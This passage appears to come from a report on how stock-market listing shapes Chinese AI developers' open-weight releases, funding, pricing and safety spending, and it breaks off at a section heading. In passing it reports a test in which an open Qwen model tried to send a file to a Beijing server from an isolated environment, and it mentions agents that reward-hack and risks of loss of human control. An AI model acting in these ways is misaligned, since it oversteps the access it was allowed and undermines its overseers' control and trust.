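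Moonshot waited longer while it was private, so listing may not explain a listed company's move from three days to nine or more, even though the change looks like the company learning to protect its revenue. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, as Willison noted. K3.1 Pro replaced K3 as Moonshot's flagship 99 days after K3's launch, so an 11-day wait gave the company exclusive use of K3 for about 11% of that time. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November, the date it had announced in advance, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

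Waiting to release the weights also reduces the publicity a developer gets. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a closed model first reaching a given score and the public release of the weights of an open model that matches it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on this measure, but would have been 52 days behind if Moonshot had published the weights on launch day. A few weeks can decide which model leads, so a long delay could mean a developer misses the headline it hoped for.

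Zhipu and MiniMax both gave safety as the reason for their latest delays. From outside, it is hard to tell a delay for safety from one that protects sales. A company that sells access to the model in the meantime may still be sincere about safety, because it can block dangerous requests to its own API but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Zhipu had some reason for caution, since it reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 security flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews. A delay that continued after safety testing had finished would be a stronger sign of a commercial motive.

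### What investors hear about open models

Official Chinese media have presented open models as attractive to shareholders. In March 2026, a Beijing city government website carried *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), a Beijing Daily article on Zhipu's listing. Among three advantages drawing international investors to Chinese developers, it lists a growing presence in open-source communities first, followed by performance and low cost. The article promoted the city's AI industry, so it is better evidence of how officials wanted investors to see open models than of why anyone bought the shares.

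Releasing a model openly also makes it easier to claim a high ranking, because the company can cite the model's place among open models alone. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. Qwen3.8-Max was fifth overall when it launched but second among open models, which makes a better headline. MiniMax used the category when it announced M4, placing the model at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models" before anyone could download it.

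Zhipu benefited even more from GLM-5.2. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that it was the first Chinese model to rank in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. Zhipu's shares had already risen by a third on the first trading day after launch. Zhipu announced the model and promised to release its weights at the same time, so the rise cannot show how much investors valued the weights.

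When the companies address shareholders, they seem to focus more on revenue. Zhipu, for example, told them to expect more use of its API after it launched GLM-5.2. Alibaba published its September-quarter results three days after it launched Qwen4-Max. In its summary of the results, 凤凰网 reported that revenue from AI laboratories and applications had risen 51% to 4.4 billion yuan and that the new model had 2.4 trillion parameters, but it did not mention the model's weights. News summaries omit a lot, so this is only weak evidence that investors did not care about the weights.

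The Shanghai exchange's June guideline gives open weights a more formal role by requiring some applicants to disclose their download rankings. Closed models cannot be downloaded, so a company subject to this rule has a reason to release a popular open model before it applies. The model does not have to be its flagship, since a small one that runs on a single machine may attract more downloads than one with trillions of parameters. Alibaba's policy of opening only the smaller Qwen4 models would satisfy the requirement.

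### Do free weights take away sales?

Other companies sell Zhipu's models. Mistral offered GLM-5.3 and later added GLM-5.4. ByteDance, a direct competitor, began offering a GLM-5.4 API through its cloud business on 2 December, according to 第一财经, and its office assistant had given subscribers access earlier. That early access must have come through an arrangement with Zhipu, which may have been paid for it. GLM-5.2 is covered by the MIT licence, so other companies can host it without asking or paying Zhipu.

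Zhipu's API revenue in the first half of 2026 was 28 times what it had been a year earlier, even though the company published the weights of GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 in that period and raised its prices twice. Customers apparently had reasons to pay Zhipu rather than run the models themselves or look for a cheaper host. Running a 750-billion-parameter model takes expensive equipment, and a coding subscription is easier to set up.

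A shortage of computing power probably reduced the revenue Zhipu lost by releasing its weights. If Zhipu cannot serve everyone who wants its models, a waiting customer can replace one who leaves for another host, so *s* in the formula above can be large without reducing sales. Once Zhipu has enough chips, every customer who leaves will cost it revenue, and it will have more reason to delay or restrict the release of its weights. The shortage may also explain why shareholders have not objected so far. It cannot be the only factor in release decisions, because Alibaba was also short of computing power and still withheld Qwen4-Max.

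Zhipu charges the same for GLM-5.4's API as for the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), although each answer takes more computing. Competition from cheaper models is a more likely reason than competition from other companies hosting the free weights. Those hosts would face the same higher cost, so Zhipu could have passed it on without becoming more expensive than they are.

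MiniMax may find it easier than Zhipu to keep customers after it publishes M4's weights. It has built a system that moves most of the model's working memory from scarce, fast chips to ordinary solid-state drives, and says this lets M4 run efficiently on Huawei's chips. A host that has only the weights might have to build something similar to match MiniMax's costs. If MiniMax publishes the system too, or explains it well enough for others to copy, the advantage will not last long.

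### Other reasons to publish

Some foreign companies will not send their data to a Chinese server. Publishing weights lets Zhipu reach them, though it may earn nothing directly from them. Mistral, for example, runs Zhipu's GLM-5.4 in Europe and sells it to customers who want "sovereign AI", meaning AI whose operation they control. Publishing weights does not remove all distrust. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere said in October that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. But open weights let Cohere examine the model independently, and they let customers block such connections.

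Zhipu and MiniMax need open-weight releases to reach customers abroad more than Alibaba does, because Alibaba already has data centres and sales staff there. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are private, have the same motive, so this gives no reason to expect listed and private companies of similar size to behave differently.

**Selling cloud services.** Alibaba Cloud has 46.6% of the Chinese market for access to language models through the cloud, according to an estimate by the research company IDC that 第一财经 reported in October. If users of an open Qwen model chose among Chinese clouds in proportion to their present market shares, Alibaba would keep nearly half of the business. Zhipu has no cloud of that size and would keep much less of the business from its own open models. Yet Alibaba is the only company in the table to have closed a flagship outright, although by this reasoning it should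 be the most willing to publish one. Selling cloud services better explains the release of its smaller models, which bring in developers who may later pay for the larger ones.

Releasing weights may help a company recruit engineers who prefer an employer whose models outsiders can study. But a company that mainly wanted to impress engineers could publish a detailed description of its model and keep the weights closed. MiniMax published such a description of M4 before it released the weights, covering the model's method for reading long inputs and its training across 28 specialist fields.

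Officials have praised open models, and the exchange's guideline on downloads also favors them. But this encouragement applied to Alibaba equally in August and November, so it cannot explain why the company released one flagship model's weights but withheld the next one's. It may help explain why even Alibaba still publishes smaller models.

### What the private companies suggest

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against the idea that companies publish weights mainly to please investors. According to Lambert's timeline, it released V2 in May 2024, V3 that December and R1 in January 2025. It took no outside money until June 2026, so it had been releasing the weights of its best models for two years before it had any outside shareholders.

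Moonshot is a less clear case because it has always relied on investors. On 3 December 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model, scoring 337 on the index Raschka used, against 368 for the best closed model. Moonshot published it while preparing to list in Hong Kong, when publicity was especially valuable. Franzen's report on the launch covered allegations about paid influencers, which, if true, would show a private company making a strong effort to get attention. But Moonshot had published K2 in July 2025, five months before its founder told staff that private markets were the better source of money.

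Two listed American companies show that public shareholders can tolerate large open releases. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open model on Raschka's measure, on 1 December 2026. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, when the model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier. Like Alibaba, both companies earn most of their money from other businesses.

Among the Chinese developers, the type of business predicts open-weight releases better than ownership does. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot sell little besides AI, lack a large customer base of their own and have all published flagship weights, whether listed or private. Alibaba can sell a closed flagship to its existing cloud customers, so it gains less from the publicity of an open release and can more freely change its policy from one model to the next.

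## DeepSeek and Moonshot: what private investors ask for

In June 2026 outside investors put about 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, and most of them accepted no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. Zhipu's and MiniMax's public shareholders, by contrast, could sell on any trading day. If shareholder pressure changes what an AI company does, the effect should have been very small at DeepSeek.

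### From one hedge fund to 155 billion yuan

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng built. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that High-Flyer named the new organisation in May 2023 and gave it the aim of human-level AI. For the next three years, only High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek. Liang's stated principles were no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*.

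DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, dropped his rule against taking outside money in April 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported early talk of raising at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. Two months later, DeepSeek had raised about $7.4 billion.

| Stage | Money raised | Value of the company afterwards | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
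| May 2023 to June 2026 | Not public | – | High-Flyer |
| First round, June 2026 | about 50 billion yuan | about 400 billion yuan | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion; the battery maker CATL, 5 billion |
| Second round, October 2026 | about 105.5 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan | Tencent and CATL's funds, about 10 billion each; China Mobile and a CITIC Securities entity, about 8 billion each |

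The contributors' amounts in the second round are estimates, calculated by applying percentages from company registration records to the total. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported the percentages.

DeepSeek began its second funding round within weeks of closing the first, seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. In late July it told prospective investors that it would not sign agreements in the coming days, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. This was partly because Liang was frustrated that remarks attributed to him, from a meeting with the first round's investors, had spread online. The talks later resumed, and DeepSeek raised its target twice, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China’s AI leader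 DeepSeek raises $15B*.

DeepSeek doubled the size of its funding round from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion but kept its valuation at about 500 billion, according to 孔 (2026) in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. With so many willing investors, it could probably have asked for a higher valuation. If the valuation had been a fifth higher, the existing owners would have given up 14.7% of the company for the final sum instead of 17.1%. 孔 infers that Liang cared more about who the shareholders were than about the price.

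Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Zhipu's market value in June was $95 billion, compared with $59 billion for DeepSeek. By 24 November Zhipu was worth about $21 billion, while DeepSeek's latest round had valued it at $92 billion. Investors may have come to prefer DeepSeek, but as a private company it did not have its valuation tested by a month of falling AI shares.

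### What the June investors gave up

In June, most investors put money into DeepSeek through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They have a financial interest in the partnership's DeepSeek shares but no say in how it votes them, and they cannot sell for five years. China's state-backed AI investment fund, by contrast, invested directly and kept its voting rights, The Decoder reported.

The state fund has a tiny vote because its 1 billion yuan bought only about 0.25% of a company worth 400 billion yuan. Any influence it has over DeepSeek comes from the government behind it, whose regulators must approve a Shanghai listing.

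The other investors gave up less power than the terms suggest, because their 30 billion yuan bought only about 7.5% of the company. Votes will matter more as DeepSeek sells more shares. If Liang put nothing into the second round, outsiders now own about 23.5%. Selling another 10% in a listing would raise that to about 31%, close to the one-third needed to block changes to a Chinese company's constitution. The partnership will therefore protect Liang more after a listing than it did in June.

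More immediately, the lock-up means DeepSeek's managers do not have to worry that a disappointing model will make the June investors leave. If the lock-up runs for the full five years whether or not DeepSeek lists, those investors can't sell until mid-2031, whereas Zhipu's cornerstone investors could sell after six months.

DeepSeek still had to worry about its next funding round, because it was looking for new money almost at once and investors with no vote and no right to sell can still refuse to invest again.

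### Do the October terms match?

The structure looks the same, but the rights attached to it are not public. Registration records show that the second round's investors are in a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan, or 17.1% of the company's valuation afterwards, so the partnership appears to hold all the shares sold in the round. That leaves almost none that an investor could have bought directly, as the state AI fund did in June.

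Yicai Global reported that DeepSeek has not disclosed the other terms, so it is unknown whether these investors also accepted a five-year lock-up or whether Liang controls the partnership's votes. These investors probably have little say, because investors in a limited partnership normally leave voting to its manager. Whether they accepted the lock-up is harder to guess, because people who invest a few months before a planned listing may expect to sell sooner.

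DeepSeek's terms also don't show what private investors usually ask for, because a company with more willing investors than it needs can turn away anyone who wants a board seat or a revenue target. In the fullest transcript in circulation, Liang tells the June investors that he carefully chose those whose interests were closest to DeepSeek's.

Many of the investors have something to gain besides a higher valuation. Tencent uses DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek adapted its October version of V4.1 Flash to work well with Tencent's coding and office assistants. China Mobile and China Telecom invested too, as did phone and car makers that may want AI in their products. Such investors may care more about good, cheap models than about DeepSeek's profit.

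### The transcript of Liang's investor meeting

Liang spoke to prospective investors online for almost four hours on 20 May 2026, according to a transcript that spread in July. 虎嗅网 warned that software had produced the transcript, that its numbers might be wrong and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told reporters the content was genuine. 华尔街见闻 republished a version that Tencent Tech had arranged into 118 remarks. Tencent Tech is a news outlet owned by one of DeepSeek's largest investors, which makes a complete fabrication less likely.

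Liang was pitching for tens of billions of yuan, so he had reason to present DeepSeek as both principled and profitable. His figures for its costs and sales were unaudited, and the host asked listeners not to pass on details such as the number of chips. A listed company would have much less freedom to share such details with selected investors before telling the public.

### Prices that recover the equipment cost in ten months

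Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. The two figures agree if the equipment lasts five years (60 months), the life he assumed for Nvidia chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He expected Huawei's chips to last three years at most, which would return 3.6 times their cost.

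This payback is much faster than Alibaba's three-year target. For every 100 yuan of equipment, DeepSeek would need to earn about 120 yuan a year after running costs, and Alibaba about 33. The figures show that a private company can set itself a more demanding target than a listed one, but they exclude research and training, so they do not show that DeepSeek as a whole is more profitable. One listener objected that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

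DeepSeek's actual payback may be even faster. According to 孔, the company reported in October that its V4.1 Flash service earned $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip earning around the clock would bring in about $277,000 in ten months, several times the usual price of an Nvidia H100. Idle hours and running costs would account for part of the difference.

Liang still presented the prices as a sacrifice. He said that customers would use almost as much if DeepSeek doubled its prices, so its revenue would nearly double. DeepSeek's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $1 billion by October, so if Liang was right, the company was giving up almost another $1 billion a year. Public shareholders would probably ask why. He might answer that rivals would take DeepSeek's customers if it charged more, but that would make the low prices ordinary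 competition rather than a sacrifice.

He also said that DeepSeek first priced one model high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of the original. This was probably V4 Pro, whose 75% discount DeepSeek made permanent. The story seems to conflict with his claim about demand, because a high price limits demand only if customers respond to price. Both could be true if customers are sensitive to high prices but stop caring about price once a model is cheap enough.

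Liang recalled that many employees cheered the price cut in the company's group chat. He called keeping the team together DeepSeek's one essential interest. DeepSeek's staff may have more influence over prices than its shareholders, because employees who want cheap models can leave for a rival, while the June investors can neither vote nor sell.

Zhipu and Alibaba, both listed companies, made their models cheaper to run in 2026. This contradicts Liang's argument that commercial companies have little reason to make their models efficient, since lower costs lead to lower prices and less revenue. When chips are scarce, a more efficient model lets a company serve more customers.

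### Why Liang expected open weights to cost little

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would probably publish the weights of even its strongest model, and that the public version would be the same as the one DeepSeek runs itself. He contrasted this with Zhipu, which he thought released its open models reluctantly.

Liang's commercial argument for publishing weights depends on what DeepSeek charges. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 yuan to process some text and charges 6. Another host can profitably undercut that price only if its own cost is below 6 yuan, which Liang believed outside hosts could not manage. If DeepSeek charged 100 yuan, a host with costs of 20 could take its customers. A company that accepts a moderate margin can therefore publish its weights and lose few sales, but seeking the highest possible margin gives it a reason to keep them closed.

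This protection lasts only while other hosts remain inefficient. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models across large groups of chips, which should help other hosts lower their costs. A company that was mainly protecting its API revenue would be unlikely to publish it. Liang had told investors that he wanted others to run the models successfully and that the market was big enough to share.

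DeepSeek made that release four months after taking outside money. Its new investors had not stopped it from giving away valuable technology, but it was also completing a funding round, and the publicity could help with that.

### Revenue as a by-product

Liang described consumer and business sales as by-products of research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. He said a full shift to commercialisation was far off, and that planning product lines at any time in the past three years would have been a waste of effort.

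Yet he also told investors that if progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling its API, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. Before the first round had closed, he was already discussing how DeepSeek might look to public shareholders.

He estimated that $1 billion of annualised revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. DeepSeek reached that level by October, after doubling its revenue in about three months, but its costs were rising too. In September it had about 300 employees and announced that it would hire 150 more, 金融界 reported.

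DeepSeek also planned to start charging developers 5 yuan per thousand uses of its search tools from 1 November. It still sold no consumer subscriptions in October. The search charge is small, and it came after the outside investment and before any listing, so public shareholders cannot be the cause.

### Money that was hard to spend

Liang said a shortage of chips limited DeepSeek more than a shortage of money. The company would buy as many chips as it could at a reasonable price, and he said spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an outstanding result for the purchasing department. At the time, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it added in the previous month or two.

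He also said that all 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest foreign ones, which he thought would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The two statements are compatible because chip supply limited how much DeepSeek could spend that year, but money would become the limit if it could buy chips freely.

At 20 billion yuan a year, DeepSeek's two rounds would pay for almost eight years of purchases. Rising computing costs forced it to reconsider outside money, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*. Keeping staff may also have been a reason to raise so much. Liang said the first round had greatly reduced the risk of losing employees, because they held share options that were now worth a lot. An outside investor's purchase gives those options a price, which High-Flyer's money could not do.

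The problem persisted, and by September ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals had hired some of DeepSeek's researchers. DeepSeek planned to use part of the money from the second round to recruit and keep staff. A listing would eventually let employees sell their shares, which would make the options more attractive but could also lead to the departures Google warned of.

### What "restraint" meant

Liang repeatedly called restraint a strategy. He meant that DeepSeek should take a limited profit, stay out of markets such as video generation and leave many applications to other companies. He argued that a company that tried to capture a large share of the economic gains from AI would meet more resistance, so asking for less made AGI more likely.

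In the same meeting he said that DeepSeek would spare no effort to push the limits of model size, and he looked forward to models that develop their own successors, so he was not proposing to limit risk. A low API price is not evidence that DeepSeek tests its models for safety.

Investors who put money in after this pitch had heard that profit would not come first. They may still have cared about profit but expected to make more from AGI or a stock market listing than from higher API prices.

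### Moonshot's changing choice

Moonshot has no hedge fund behind it and has always needed investors. When Yang Zhilin defended private funding at the end of 2025, Moonshot had just raised more than $500 million and held over 10 billion yuan in cash, Caixin reported. Zhipu raised HK$4.17 billion (about $535 million) in its flotation a week later. Yang's argument was reasonable at the time, because Moonshot had raised about as much as Zhipu without publishing accounts.

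By the summer, public investors were offering far more than private ones. In June, private investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion, less than a third of Zhipu's market value. To raise $4 billion, roughly what Zhipu raised in July, Moonshot would have had to sell about 12% of itself at that valuation, compared with about 4% for Zhipu. That difference gave Moonshot a good reason to apply for a listing.

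The advantage then disappeared. Moonshot's last private round valued it at about $50 billion, according to 孔, more than twice Zhipu's market value in late November. If AI shares have not recovered and Moonshot still lists in early 2027 as planned, cheaper money will be a poor explanation for the listing. Better explanations would be that early investors want to sell, or that Moonshot needs more cash than private investors can supply.

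Moonshot has not published what its investors require. Start-up investors can often demand their money back if the company fails to list by a deadline. If Moonshot's investors have this right, they could put more pressure on the company than a falling share price would, because it would have to find the cash to repay them. Hong Kong prospectuses normally describe such rights, so Moonshot's should show whether its investors have them.

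### DeepSeek prepares for public shareholders

孔 reported that in late August DeepSeek began preparing for a Shanghai listing, and that Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm Hillhouse, joined as finance chief in September. In October, TechNode relayed a report that DeepSeek was speeding up its preparations and might list early in 2027.

That would be quick compared with Zhipu, which took about 14 months to get from the start of its pre-listing guidance to the regulator's inspection, although it also listed in Hong Kong during that time. Officials may move faster for DeepSeek, since the state AI fund is a shareholder and the exchange's June guideline suits the company well.

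CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing, and one of its entities is among the largest investors in the second round. CITIC therefore earns fees if DeepSeek lists and also gains if the shares do well.

The June investors are less likely to be driving the plan. If their lock-up still applies once the company is public, they could not sell until about four years after a 2027 listing. Staff options and the cost of computing explain the timing better, as does newer investors' wish to sell, if their terms allow it.

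The contrast with Zhipu and MiniMax has already weakened since spring 2026. DeepSeek now has dozens of outside investors, a finance chief and a reason to show growing revenue in a prospectus. If DeepSeek and Moonshot both list in 2027, ByteDance will be the only private company left among the eight developers compared here, and its advertising income makes it a poor match for either.

### What to compare before and after

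| Decision | DeepSeek in 2026 | A change that would suggest pressure from public shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Equipment pays for itself in about ten months | Higher prices when costs and rivals' prices have not risen |
| Open weights | Liang promises the same weights that DeepSeek runs itself | A closed flagship, or a longer wait before publication |
| Revenue | API and search charges; no consumer subscriptions in October | Subscriptions or advertising soon after poor results |
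| Computing | Perhaps 20 billion yuan in the year, limited by chip supply | Purchases that fall with the share price while chips are available |
| Research | Staff choose their own work for about half their time | Less free time, or departures once staff can sell shares |

The best baseline for these comparisons is the period before April 2026, when High-Flyer still paid all of DeepSeek's costs. A change between then and the listing would suggest the influence of outside investment or preparation for the listing. A change that began only after trading started would be better evidence that public shareholders had an effect.

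Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek could help separate the effect of having a share price from the effect of frequent financial reporting. If Moonshot listed only in Hong Kong, it would have to report half as often as DeepSeek would in Shanghai. If only DeepSeek cut long-term research after listing, quarterly reporting might be the cause, but if both companies did, the share price would be the more likely cause.

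## Safety spending and the freedom to delay a release

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 and announced that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety. Zhipu had been listed for seven months. A listed company can therefore delay releasing weights for safety, though this delay was short and Zhipu was selling access to the model for much of it.

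### Testing, delaying and following content rules

A developer can pay people to test whether its model would help someone break into computers or make a weapon. If the results are worrying, it can delay or withhold the model. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China, whether listed or private, must filter answers that break state content rules, so filtering is little evidence of how cautious a company is by choice.

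These activities are easy to confuse, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates it as "Safety/Security" in the title of a report by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT found that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise malicious use and the risks of the most advanced models. A Chinese company could therefore spend heavily on *anquan* without testing whether its model can write code to attack a power company.

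ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety is weak evidence that the company spends more on safety. The department ranks alongside the company's model laboratory and its Douyin business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). But it grew out of a data team, and its reported work of finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data is mostly ordinary work on data quality.

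### How listing could affect safety spending

Safety testing is the kind of long-term spending that Stein's model predicts managers will cut under share price pressure. The testing lowers profit immediately, and its benefit is the absence of accidents.

Private owners may also spend too little on safety, for a different reason, because other people can bear most of the losses from an accident. Suppose 40 million yuan of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, and the accident would cost the company 3 billion yuan and other people 20 billion. On average, the tests would save the company 30 million yuan and everyone else 200 million. Even a patient owner who counts only the company's money will refuse to spend 40 million to save 30 million.

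If the courts would make the company pay 5 billion yuan of other people's losses, the tests would save it 80 million yuan, and a patient owner would pay for them. A manager who cares about today's share price might still refuse, because investors would see profit fall by 40 million yuan and give no credit for the lower risk. By the earlier formula for good projects that lower the share price, this manager would pay for the tests only if today's price had less than half the weight in the decision. Listing can therefore add to the problem, but it does not create the larger gap between the company's losses and everyone else's.

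Safety spending at a company of Zhipu's size may be too small for investors to notice. If Zhipu had spent 2% of its research budget on safety in the first half of 2026 (an invented share), the cost would have been about 43 million yuan. Doubling that would have increased the adjusted loss by about 2%, in a half-year when total research spending rose by more than 500 million yuan. Shareholders would hardly have objected to an increase too small to notice, and managers would have gained little by cutting the spending.

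Delaying a release can cost much more, especially before a share sale. Zhipu's API brought in about 4.6 million yuan a day in the first half. If a new model raised those sales by a fifth, a one-month delay would lose about 27 million yuan in revenue. But if the delay also lowered the share price by 10% just before the September placement, Zhipu would have had to issue 24.4 million shares instead of 22 million to raise the same amount. At the actual sale price, the extra shares would have been worth about HK$1.7 billion, more than fifty times the lost revenue. A private company faces a similar cost if it delays a model just before a funding round, although it can more easily show investors the unfinished model in confidence.

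Listing could also make a company more careful. A listing company must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors who buy its shares can seek compensation if the prospectus misleads them. Hong Kong requires independent directors and an audit committee, and its governance code asks each company to have a channel for reporting wrongdoing or explain why it has none. Listed companies must also publish a yearly report on environmental and social matters, including product safety. Under these rules, a worried employee or director has more formal ways to object than a founder-run private company has to provide.

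However, the product safety items were designed for ordinary goods. One item, for example, is the percentage of products the company recalled for health and safety reasons. A model developer can report that figure without disclosing whether its model helps people write malware.

### What the filings disclose

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax set aside money specifically for safety among the main uses of the funds it raised by listing. Zhipu raised HK$4.17 billion after costs and assigned 70% to research on general-purpose models, according to the financial website etnet. It assigned 10% each to its platform for selling model access, partnerships and investments, and working capital.

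MiniMax assigned about 90% of the roughly HK$3.8 billion from its Hong Kong IPO to research and development, according to Liao (2025) in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. The other 10%, or HK$381.8 million, was for working capital and general purposes, according to MiniMax's prospectus, *Global Offering*. The reported uses of the money from both companies' later share sales did not include safety either.

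The companies may still have spent some of this money on safety. The pay of researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities usually comes from the research budget, and the computers they use are part of computing costs. Accounting standards require a company to report its total research and development expense but not a separate figure for safety, and Alibaba's results do not give one.

Investors have no figure for safety spending, so whether they want more or less of it, they can respond only to total costs or to events such as an accident or a delayed launch. The missing figure also prevents a direct comparison with DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance, which publish no accounts.

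Filings are more useful on legal risk. Before listing, MiniMax told investors that the owners of well-known film and animation characters were suing it over videos and images made with Hailuo AI. The owners sought damages and a court order, arguing that MiniMax was liable for what its users made as well as its own conduct. The disclosure gave shareholders a reason to ask about the app's controls. But it concerns copyright, where an identifiable owner can sue. Victims of a cyberattack would find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used, so a developer has less reason to expect a claim or to warn investors about one.

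News accounts of 2026 results calls at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu focused on capital spending, cash flow, margins and sales. None of them mentions an investor asking how the company tests for dangerous abilities. Investors may still have asked, because such accounts leave out most of a call.

### Safety grades for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares two listed Chinese developers with a private one. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

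| Area | Zhipu (listed) | Alibaba Cloud (part of a listed company) | DeepSeek (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Preparation for extreme risks | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |
| Overall score, out of 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

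DeepSeek, the only private company of the three, scored lowest, but there was a one-in-three chance of that happening at random. All three received an F for risk assessment, the area closest to safety testing as defined here. The grades of companies outside China do not show a simple link with listing either. Anthropic and OpenAI, both private at the time of grading, came first and second, while France's Mistral, also private, came last.

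Between the winter 2025 edition, when Zhipu was still private, and the summer of 2026, its grade slipped from D to D−, while DeepSeek's fell from D to F. This slight difference in Zhipu's favour does not establish that listing helped, because the institute also added two indicators and a new expert over that period, and letter grades are too coarse to measure such a small effect.

The difference in grades could also come from disclosure rather than safety. The institute relied mainly on public documents, so a company that published its test results would get a better grade than one that ran the same tests without publishing them. The institute acknowledged that it could not easily separate poor practice from poor transparency. Zhipu answered its survey, but Alibaba, which is listed, and DeepSeek, which is private, did not.

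The experts gave all three companies nearly the same advice, which was to publish a whistleblower policy and a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to regulation in China rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Zhipu's F for governance suggests that the formal duties of being listed had done little for AI safety in the company's first five months on the exchange.

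The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will create reputational pressure that offsets the profit motive. A listed company should feel that pressure more if investors sell its shares after a bad grade. But Zhipu's shares more than doubled in June, soon after the evidence cutoff, while its safety record was weak. Those investors were evidently interested in GLM-5.2 and the American order on rival models.

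### Commitments and outside tests

In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which called for signatories to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Zhipu was still a private company when it missed that deadline, so its stock market listing cannot explain the failure. Listing did not quickly correct it either, as Zhipu had still not published a full framework when the institute collected its evidence in 2026.

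Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March 2025, reported that seventeen Chinese companies had also endorsed a domestic set of safety commitments. Zhipu and MiniMax were both private then, so the scheme was probably not meant to satisfy stock market investors. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated it, according to China Daily. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that thirteen companies later signed commitments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The commitments are voluntary, and signing them is weak evidence of how much testing a company pays for.

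Independent tests are better evidence than signed commitments. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 developers for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of human control. The platform's main finding in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen several-fold. These industry-wide trends do not separate listed companies from private ones.

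DeepSeek has done more on safety than its F grade might suggest. In October Concordia AI described how the company was reducing *reward hacking* by agents, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. DeepSeek has also set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model. Both came after the institute's June cut-off. They also came after DeepSeek took outside money and began preparing to list, so they are poor evidence of how it would behave without investors.

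### Why Zhipu waited for GLM-5.3

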